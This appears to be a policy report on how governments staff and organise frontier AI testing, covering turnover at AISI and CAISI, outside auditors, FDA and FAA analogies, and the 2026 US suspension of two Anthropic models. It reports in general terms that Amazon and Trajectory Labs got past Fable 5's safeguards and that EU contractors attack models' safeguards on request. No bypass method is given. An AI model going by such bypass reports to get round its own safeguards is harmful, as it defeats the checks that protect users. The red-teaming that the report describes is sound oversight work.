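where H is what the worker knew at the start, a is what he or she learns each year, and d is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Take a worker who starts with 100 units of knowledge and learns 20 a year. If 5 percent of the tasks change each year, the worker's value in the fifth year is about 147. If 20 percent change, it is about 74, so the worker has studied steadily for four years and is worth less than on the first day.

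The model also predicts that quick learners will leave fast-changing jobs, because what they learn doesn't build up. The data support this prediction. People who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in a technical job at 24, but no more likely by 40. A government that recruits very able testers should probably expect many of them to leave even if it pays well.

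The study is a limited guide to AI testing. It measures what employers asked for and what they paid, which is only indirect evidence of what people knew. Most of the earnings results compare people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. The job adverts end in 2019, before companies sold modern chatbots. Deming and Noray did not study government AI staff, so their figures do not measure how quickly the knowledge of testers at AISI or CAISI goes out of date.

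People can also replace an outdated skill quickly. Deming and Noray mention a study by Horton and Tambe of programmers who used Adobe Flash, a tool for web animation. After Apple said it would no longer support Flash, demand for the skill collapsed, but the programmers' wages held up because they soon learned other tools.

Popular articles often give technical skills a "half-life" of a few years. Such a figure is unreliable without a source that explains whose skills were measured and how. Even a well-sourced figure would suit testers badly. With a half-life of two and a half years, a person who learned nothing new would keep about 6 percent of their knowledge after ten years. Knowledge of prompting tricks could fade that fast, but knowledge of statistics is unlikely to.

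### Pay and terms

The surest way to keep testers current is to give them a steady supply of new models to test. AISI's job adverts offer access to several unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* also lists five days a year for learning, with a stipend. That is about 2 percent of a working year, so staff must learn most of what they need from testing and their own research.

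Pay is the obvious difficulty. In September 2026, AISI advertised a post paying between £65,000 and £145,000, according to AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*. At the top level, about half of the total is a basic salary of £74,605, and the rest is a "technical allowance". The employer's pension contribution, 28.97 percent of basic salary, adds about £21,600. The New York Times put the maximum salary at about $195,000 and reported that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year for the top salary would take a pay cut of about 90 percent.

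The ordinary American federal pay scale stops at around $200,000, close to AISI's maximum, though agencies have some ways to pay more. The European Commission has recruited technical specialists for the AI Office as contract agents, fixed-term staff who can normally stay no more than six years in total. That limit brings in new people but also forces out good testers who want to stay.

Some people accept the lower pay for a while. Staff at AISI described their time there to the newspaper as a "tour of duty". The institute also takes people on loan from other employers and on consulting contracts. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profits. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show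 how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

Short stays are hard to combine with secret work. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, which is a great help because so many experts live in California. But the usual security clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest normally requires ten. A recruit from San Francisco could finish a two-year tour at about the time they first qualified for clearance.

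AISI does not seem to publish a turnover rate, but several of its early leaders have left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind and became chief scientist, announced after about two years in the job that he was leaving for family reasons. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would remain an adviser, which is an easy way for an institute to keep some of a leaver's knowledge.

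The institute's leadership has changed too. In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim head, replacing Oliver Ilott (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed that month's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In between, Burnham's government decided to disband the department that housed the institute. Tarassenko was warning about this upheaval when he made his remark about three generations of models, because he expected the new department to take a year to get going. However, famous departures are weak evidence of how long ordinary testers stay, and AISI kept producing new tests throughout.

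### The American centre's troubles

CAISI's staff have had less security. In February 2025, journalists reported that the Trump administration was preparing to dismiss probationary employees across NIST. Federal staff are on probation for their first year or two, when they are much easier to dismiss. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had been set up little more than a year earlier to bring in new expertise, so nearly all its staff were on probation. The institute survived, and in July 2026 Transformer wrote that it was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

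In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not known about the choice beforehand. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which said it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding and thanked him for his willingness to serve.

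Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. Ball called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". Two months later, Ball joined OpenAI to lead a new policy team, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had a long career in government and universities but resigned after three months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information (relayed in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). AISI's adverts ask applicants for a record of published papers, and people who have published usually want to keep publishing. CAISI no longer publishes its research, according to ABC News, and it cannot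 promise that a job will last, so it has to recruit from a smaller pool.

Transformer suggested that writing CAISI's role into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would, might give it the stability to attract more talent. Such a law could protect the office and its duties, but it would not necessarily stop a president from rejecting a director because of where they used to work.

### What turnover costs a team

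Imagine a team of 40 testers, about the size of the AI Office's safety unit. A quarter of them leave each year, and each departure costs six months of work, partly while the post is empty and partly while the newcomer learns the job. Ten departures then cost

10 × 0.5 = 5 person-years,

or an eighth of the team's capacity. The government pays for some of that lost time and gets little testing in return.

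But departures also make room for people with newer knowledge. Suppose instead that everyone serves a fixed term and start dates are spread evenly.

| Length of term | Departures a year | Capacity lost | Average time since joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 10 person-years (25%) | 1 year |
| 4 years | 10 | 5 person-years (12.5%) | 2 years |
| 8 years | 5 | 2.5 person-years (6%) | 4 years |

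Cutting the term from four years to two makes the average tester's outside experience one year more recent but takes another five person-years of work annually. The shorter term is worthwhile only if testers learn much less inside government than outside. At a body that gets new models every few weeks, they may learn about as much on the job, in which case longer terms would be better. Shorter terms make more sense at a body that seldom gets a model before release.

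A manager can limit the loss from a planned departure, but not a sudden one, by hiring the successor early so that the two overlap. The averages can also obscure a serious loss in a particular subject. A team of 40 might have only two people who understand pathogens, and losing one of them would be a small loss for the team overall but would halve its capacity to judge a biology test.

### Hiring from the companies under test

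Most people who have recently worked on frontier models did so at the companies that a regulator has to test, and some still own shares in them. Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale "expensive". A strict rule on shares removes an obvious conflict of interest, but as the companies grow more valuable, it also deters candidates more than the salary does.

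Even after selling their shares in a developer, testers may hesitate to embarrass it if they hope to work there later. Testers who have never worked in industry may hesitate for the same reason. Britain had a related dispute in 2026, when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She also asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person stand aside from certain decisions.

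When testers stand aside from work on a former employer's models, the team loses the people who know that company's systems best. If ten of a team's 40 testers came from one company and could not work on its models for a year, 30 would be left to test each of its releases. A regulator could let the ten advise on how to run a test while colleagues ran it and wrote the conclusions, though their advice could also be biased.

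Borrowing staff also raises the question of who pays them. The Washington Examiner's article was about technology donors' influence on policy under Biden. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

Recruits with no financial interest in a company can still bring its habits of thought. Irving wrote that he joined AISI believing most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside the companies, a view he later called "a bad take". He thought that developers' safety efforts fell within a fairly narrow range, partly because of groupthink. A government team made up entirely of developers' former employees might repeat the developers' oversights in good faith, and its tests would then add little. Also hiring academics, security specialists and intelligence staff, as AISI does, offers some protection.

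### Whether AI tools help

AI tools could slow the loss of skill. A tester who returns after a year away can ask a model to explain unfamiliar software, write the code for a test and list what has changed. Like the Flash programmers, the tester may need only a short time to catch up, and a gap in practice matters less if tools shorten that time.

AI tools could also speed up the loss of testers' knowledge. Many testers learn what tends to go wrong by reading failed attempts, and an agent that reads the records for them takes away that practice. The tester may not notice the loss until the agent misses something. AI tools also help developers build new models faster, so knowledge of any particular model is useful for less time. It isn't clear which effect is larger. A team could get some evidence about its own staff by having them read a random sample of records without help every few months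 and checking whether they still catch as many faults as before.

### Two conclusions from the same fact

Supporters of in-house testing say that officials must keep running tests to be able to judge them, because practical knowledge goes out of date quickly. An official who ran tests in 2024 and then moved into management has outdated habits but still has the confidence of someone who has done the job. Regular testing corrects those habits and adds little work, since the agency needs the results anyway.

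This argument is strongest for knowledge that nobody publishes. AISI and Irregular published their finding about token budgets, and any official who read it could have demanded larger budgets without running a test. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and CAISI has stopped publishing. The less testers publish, the more an official has to learn by testing models or working alongside people who test them. Much of a tester's skill may also be tacit, so officials would not learn that part by reading.

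Critics argue instead that if knowledge expires within months, a government with slow hiring, low pay and frequent reorganisations will always be behind, so it should borrow experts when it needs them. CAISI's record in 2026 is good evidence for this view, but AISI's record is evidence against it, because its staff kept finding ways round the newest safeguards while earning far less than developers pay. AISI needed unusual terms to do this, including salaries outside the civil service's normal framework for digital staff, so a government unwilling to make such exceptions should not expect the same results.

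Borrowing experts does not avoid the problem of outdated knowledge either. An agency with no current knowledge would have to choose them by reputation, and when they leave, they take with them what they learned about the government's own tests. A sensible compromise is to employ statisticians, biologists, security specialists and lawyers permanently, bring in model specialists for terms of a few years, and have the permanent staff take part in tests regularly.

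The Burns affair is a problem for the critics' plan as well. A career official has some protection against changes in political mood, but someone who leaves a company for a two-year loan to the government has to trust that the job will still be there after the move and that the government won't hold their previous employer against them.

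## What can be left to outside evaluators

A government can use experts it does not employ. METR, Irregular and Trajectory Labs all test frontier models from outside government, and Trajectory Labs got further than most in breaking Fable 5's safeguards. If such organisations can do the testing, a regulator might only have to tell them what it wants to know and read their reports.

### The case for leaving the work to them

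Brundage and colleagues make one of the fullest cases for outside evaluators. They want private companies and non-profits to audit developers using non-public evidence, such as model internals, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They doubt that governments can do this well at scale, because most struggle to hire and keep specialists, adapt to new kinds of model and match the industry's pace. They also worry that power would be too concentrated if governments, which will write and enforce the rules on AI and use AI for national security, did most of the auditing too.

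Pay supports the case for outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary limit for nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers at least five times that limit. The limit is around $200,000, so these salaries are roughly $400,000 and at least $1 million. Because these are developers' salaries, they are better evidence of what the government must compete with than of what a non-profit evaluator can offer. But a non-profit can set its own salaries and does not have to follow federal hiring rules.

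American supporters of outside oversight also point out that several departments want to run AI policy, so a testing team built in one department could end up with nothing to do if another takes charge. An independent evaluator can work for whichever department wins. Evaluators also already know the safety staff at AI developers and can work in the developers' offices, as METR did at Anthropic. Some supporters would not want government officials inside private companies at all.

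However, an evaluator on good terms with a company may judge it too leniently. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. A legal right of access would help, because a company could no longer refuse access to an evaluator that had written a harsh report. Several of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

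Even this proposal gives the government a large role. Brundage and colleagues want public authorities to set minimum standards for auditors' competence and independence, and to punish negligent audits. They also propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues therefore disagree with supporters of in-house government testing mainly about how much the officials in charge need to know.

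### Auditors hired by the developer

On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All six had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, but it set no dates. The new dates are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

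The companies have four weeks to choose an auditor. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so an auditor may start a month before it has those standards to check. A company could use that month to show the auditor its systems, or to shape the standards around what the auditor can check.

Financial audits can go wrong when the company being audited pays for them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed or tolerated enormous frauds, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. With only six companies in the accord, AI auditors could easily end up in that position. An auditor that worked for all six on equal terms would get a sixth of its income from each, and one that worked for two would get half from each.

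To reduce the conflict, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also want standard contract terms, so companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. A more thorough solution would be to charge developers a fee and let the regulator choose the auditor. American drug companies already pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing their products, but they cannot pick the reviewer.

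Officials should also ask how much an audit could establish. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out that the company has deceived them about something important. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, and nobody can yet reach the top two. A company could therefore deceive even an honest, competent auditor today.

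European rules on developers' auditors are unfinished too. The EU's code of practice relies partly on outside evaluators, but in June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and well qualified those evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

### Contractors hired by the regulator

The AI Office has also hired evaluators of its own. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divided the work into six contracts. Five deal with particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and harm to society more broadly. The sixth covers software and computing infrastructure for testing AI agents. For the five risks, contractors help the Office decide what could go wrong and what level of ability would be alarming. They also build tests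 that only the Commission can use, attack models' safeguards on request and brief the Office on new developments.

A group led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the weapons contract. It will work with the Office for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026). FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which wrote the virology test that OpenAI used on o3, and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The group also has three subcontractors.

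The contracts are small compared with the £66 million a year that Britain spends on AISI. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the whole tender at €9.08 million. If the six contracts were equal and all lasted three years, each would be worth about €500,000 a year, enough to pay for a few specialists, and the weapons group would have to split its share among six organisations.

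The AI Office can give outsiders much better access than they could negotiate for themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can require a developer to provide the source code, the weights and anything else the developer's own employees can access. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, which would help keep test questions secret even on the developer's computers.

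Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with the developer being evaluated, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months. It does not have to reject everyone who has had such a contract. A strict ban might leave few candidates, since the best evaluators tend to have worked for developers. The developer being evaluated can object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased, but the Commission decides.

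AISI has many testers of its own, but it also buys outside help. In July 2025 it awarded a contract for research and tests on hacking and autonomous abilities, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). It also commissioned an outside review of its methods for assessing risk and received offers of about £64,000, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. That is slightly less than the lowest salary AISI advertised for a tester in September 2026, which makes the review a cheap way to look for mistakes that its own staff share.

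### Federally funded research centres

The United States also gets expertise from outside the civil service through federally funded research and development centres, which a university or other organisation runs and a government agency funds under a long-term agreement. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is probably the best known. These centres can pay more than the civil service, and their agreements restrict what work they can take from anyone else.

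The Federation of American Scientists proposes using existing centres as assessors, which would provide a check on the government as well as on developers. At present, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for models' hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation considers the extra time and cost manageable, but the assessor would have to finish within the 30 days or less that the government has each model.

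In its separate proposal for a national AI laboratory, the federation recommends creating a new centre under the Commerce Department. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, while tests can stop being useful within months. A small version of the laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is more than CAISI's 2026 budget of about $15 million, so choosing a research centre probably wouldn't save a government money.

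| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The auditor, as far as its contract allows | The auditor and developer, unless a law or standard decides |
| Contractor hired by the regulator | The regulator | The contractor and regulator, as far as the law or the developer allows | The regulator, usually with the contractor's advice |
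| Federally funded research centre | The sponsoring agency | The centre and agency, including secret material if staff have clearance | The agency sets the question and the centre usually chooses the method |

A regulator that hires its own contractor avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a developer hires its own auditor, but the regulator becomes responsible for asking the right questions. A developer's auditor may know the company better and find problems that no official had thought to ask about.

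### Drug trials that the regulator does not run

The FDA, the American medicines regulator, is a useful example for people who think a regulator can leave testing to others. Drug companies design and pay for their own trials, and often hire contractors to run them. The FDA sees the plans before a company tests a new drug on people and can stop a trial it considers unsafe. When the company applies for approval, it hands over data on individual patients. FDA statisticians can then repeat the company's analysis, try other methods and look at patients the company excluded. Inspectors can also visit the clinics to compare the data with the original records.

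The painkiller celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, shows why the raw data matter. In 2000 a medical journal published six months of results suggesting that the drug caused fewer serious stomach problems than older painkillers. The trials had run for longer, and FDA reviewers, who had the complete data, found that the advantage did not hold up over the full period. Doctors could not have learned this from the published paper alone. The agency therefore kept the ulcer warning on the drug's label.

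In AI, the closest equivalent to patient data is the full record of every attempt at a task. With those records, a regulator's staff could rescore the answers, count the attempts that ran out of budget and find broken tasks. But somebody has to run the test again to learn how the model would have done with a bigger token budget or a different tool.

Some of the FDA's reasons for not repeating clinical trials hardly apply to AI. A large trial takes years, costs a great deal and exposes patients to risk, whereas even a large set of hacking tests costs only about $10,000 to run. A regulator that already has access to the model and the developer's test can therefore afford to rerun the test. Leaving tests to others saves the most when they need human volunteers or take months to design.

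The European Medicines Agency is a better example of a regulator relying on others. For most of its history it did not routinely ask for raw data on individual patients, and it began testing the practice only in 2022. Yet in 2019 the agency reported that it and the FDA had reached the same decision on more than 90 percent of 107 applications between 2014 and 2016. European officials seem to have managed well with the companies' own analyses, although they may have benefited from the FDA's work. A company that expects American statisticians to check its data has a reason to be careful with the analysis it sends to Europe. An AI regulator without testers might benefit similarly from AISI's work, as long as AISI still had access to the models.

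### What the aviation regulator knew about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft, and has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it handed most of the certification plans to Boeing as the project went on. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

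Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far each time it activated. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need said they did not.

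The other official inquiries reached similar conclusions. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and could not independently judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were good enough. The inspector general reported in 2021 that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A House of Representatives committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", along with Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness.

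The Boeing case is weaker evidence against independent evaluators than it may seem, because the people doing the checking worked for Boeing. Brundage and colleagues treat it as a warning about self-certification, and the closest parallel in AI is a developer that tests its own model. An independent firm would have had less reason to protect Boeing's schedule. But it might still have approved the software if Boeing had given it out-of-date documents, and the FAA would have been no better able to notice.

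The FAA had test pilots and engineers, and some of them knew what Boeing had changed, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. The House committee found other cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. An AI regulator could also fail to get information to the people who need it if its testers worked in a separate office from the officials who read developers' safety reports.

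The international panel said that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have asked for a closer analysis, because the software used the tail in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that MCAS could overpower the pilots' main control for raising the nose. The staff could have asked for it without a better test, as long as they knew what the software did and recognised that it was unusual.

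### Finding an error in someone else's test

The FDA and the FAA both relied on tests that others ran. The FDA's reviewers could find the weakness in the celecoxib results because they had the data and knew how to analyse them. The FAA's engineers missed the danger in MCAS partly because they did not know what they were approving. Both cases suggest that a regulator may not need to run every test but does need people who can find errors in the tests others run.

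For AI, these cases fit best with the middle version of the claim about in-house testing, in which staff can rerun a test and vary it, because some errors show up only when somebody changes the budget or the tools. An official who could only read a report and ask sensible questions would have missed the weakness in the celecoxib results. But neither agency had to invent its own tests, so the cases do not show that a regulator needs a permanent team to design them.

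American rules already require an agency to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate a new research centre's work before sponsoring the centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation proposes a laboratory that an enlarged CAISI would oversee and exchange staff with. If Congress closed CAISI to pay for the laboratory, the Commerce Department might lose the expertise required to sponsor it.

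The regulator could hire a second contractor to find the first one's errors, and this would often work, especially for a narrow question such as whether a task was broken. But the regulator would still have to choose the second contractor, decide what to give it and judge whether its criticisms were serious.

### Cost and duplication

Outside evaluators can spread their costs over several clients. A small regulator may have little work for a pathogen specialist between major releases, and if it needs one for only six weeks a year, a full-time hire would be wasteful. An outside firm can send the same person to another government or a developer the rest of the time.

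Governments and developers that use the same contractor also share its mistakes. SecureBio (2026) reports that it is now helping to build biological tests for the AI Office and had already won a contract from CAISI. OpenAI has also used SecureBio's virology test. This probably reflects well on SecureBio, but if its staff misjudged which laboratory skills matter, American officials, European officials and a leading developer could all be falsely reassured. Two governments that hire the same firm may therefore overestimate how independent their evaluations are.

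People who oppose in-house testing often complain that it duplicates work. A developer might have to explain the same model to its own auditor, AISI, CAISI and the AI Office's contractors. Each one takes time from the developer's most knowledgeable staff and adds to the risk of a leak. Developers could reasonably ask governments to accept one another's results for routine measurements, such as scores on a public benchmark.

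Some duplicate testing for dangerous abilities is worthwhile, but only if the second test is likely to fail for different reasons from the first. Only someone who knows both tests well can judge whether that is the case.

Contracts create work for officials, who have to write the specification, compare bids and check the results, and may have to start again if the danger changes halfway through. Research centres have had similar problems. After concerns about how it managed its centres, the Energy Department began overseeing them more closely, which led to complaints of micromanagement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A panel of experts quoted by the federation thought the best sponsors set only "the what" and let the laboratory decide "the how". An agency can safely do this only if it would notice a bad method.

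### When evaluators disagree

A regulator that uses several evaluators will sometimes get conflicting reports. Going with the majority can be a mistake, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Each evaluator's test finds the ability 60 percent of the time if it is there, and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time if it isn't. The tests are independent.

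If one evaluator finds the ability and another does not, the chance that the model has it is

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.40.

The regulator now hires a third evaluator. If this one finds the ability too, the chance rises to 80 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 23 percent. In that case, two of the three evaluators would have cleared the model, but it would be slightly more likely to be dangerous than before anyone had tested it. In this example a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, and a majority vote counts them equally.

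When evaluators' results differ, the regulator would learn more by finding out why. It can have the evaluators exchange their records, then run each other's tests with the same model version, tools and budget. If the results then agree, the difference came from the set-up. If one evaluator still gets the dangerous result, the others should try to explain it. An outside firm could organise this work, but the regulator would need a legal right to see everyone's records, because developers' contracts with evaluators may otherwise prevent it.

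Some disagreements are about what the results mean. Irregular and AISI, for example, may have disagreed over what counts as a hardened network. More testing would not settle which definition the regulator should use. The regulator itself has to define the danger, and should do so before the evaluators start.

In-house experts disagree as well. When the FDA reviewed the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2020, the company had run two nearly identical trials, and only one suggested a benefit. One FDA statistician thought the evidence was too weak for approval, while clinical reviewers found it persuasive. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 based instead on its effect on a protein in the brain. The reviewers still disagreed, but they had worked from the same patient data and could say exactly where they differed. An AI regulator that had only summaries from three contractors might not be able to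 tell where the contractors differed.

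## Turning a test result into a decision

When the FDA's reviewers disagreed about aducanumab, the agency still knew what it had to decide. The law set a standard of evidence, the agency had promised the company an answer by a certain date, and it had options short of full approval. Regulators need similar arrangements for findings about AI models. Without them, a finding may lead to no action, or to whatever action the most senior person involved prefers.

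Before officials see a test score, they should write down which results would trigger action. Everyone involved should know which official will decide, and by when. That official needs a range of measures, such as asking the developer to fix the model, limiting who can use it, or banning it. An official who can only ban a model will tend to do so too readily or not at all. The developer needs a quick way to appeal to someone who did not make the decision, since a frontier model can lose much of its value within months.

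EU law gives the AI Office most of this, and companies can challenge the office's fines in the EU's Court of Justice. The United States had almost none of it in June 2026, when senior officials forced two of the world's most capable models off the market about a day after hearing of a problem.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, senior officials began meeting its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides called the meetings productive, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), and the meetings helped produce the executive order of 2 June on voluntary testing. Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon were much worse. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for mass domestic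 surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The American government and AISI had reviewed Fable beforehand, and a person close to Anthropic told Politico that the government had not objected to the release.

On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that his researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he brought it up on a call about something else, and that officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico instead that the company was answering a request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

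On Friday morning Bessent spoke with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others. Officials consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". In three calls that day they pressed Amodei to withdraw the model. He argued the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. A senior White House official later said the administration had spent hours begging the company, while a person close to Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

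At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Amodei that the letter was coming. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick was acting on President Trump's direction, and that when Amodei called back to say the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

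Lutnick was using a power designed for other purposes. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security says the authority probably comes from a provision on activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction.

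It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the two models themselves and did not identify any dangerous output. The order was also very broad. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained that it barred even Canadians and Britons employed at Anthropic from research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Some of those employees might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

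A company's appeal against an export decision normally goes to the under secretary who runs the department's export bureau. That was Jeffrey Kessler, who had joined some of the calls with Amodei.

### What the testers contributed

Politico's account does not mention anyone from CAISI on those calls. CAISI's staff seem to have tested Fable a few days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence, and that the order resulted from senior officials and business leaders competing to influence the president.

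Kessler gave Congress a different account in July. He told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said the work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI.

Both accounts could be true. CAISI may have measured what the model could do, and senior officials may have relied on its results when they judged Amazon's report. But Kessler was defending his own department's order, and the government has not published the evaluation. An American official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the problem needed attention. That leaves open who ran the tests and whether they were finished before the letter went out.

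Testers had a clearer effect on how Anthropic got the controls on its models lifted. The company sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA said Anthropic's changes were not good enough, according to the same official, and the company made more. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

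According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had also thought highly of Fable's original safeguards. This does not contradict their rejection of the first repair, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. A decision-maker who knew that the safeguards were strong overall but that one technique got past them might have demanded a repair and left the model running.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable order, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. It was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure every relevant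 part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI agreed and opened the model to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July.

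Accounts differed on whether the government had approved anything. A source told Axios that OpenAI had received a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

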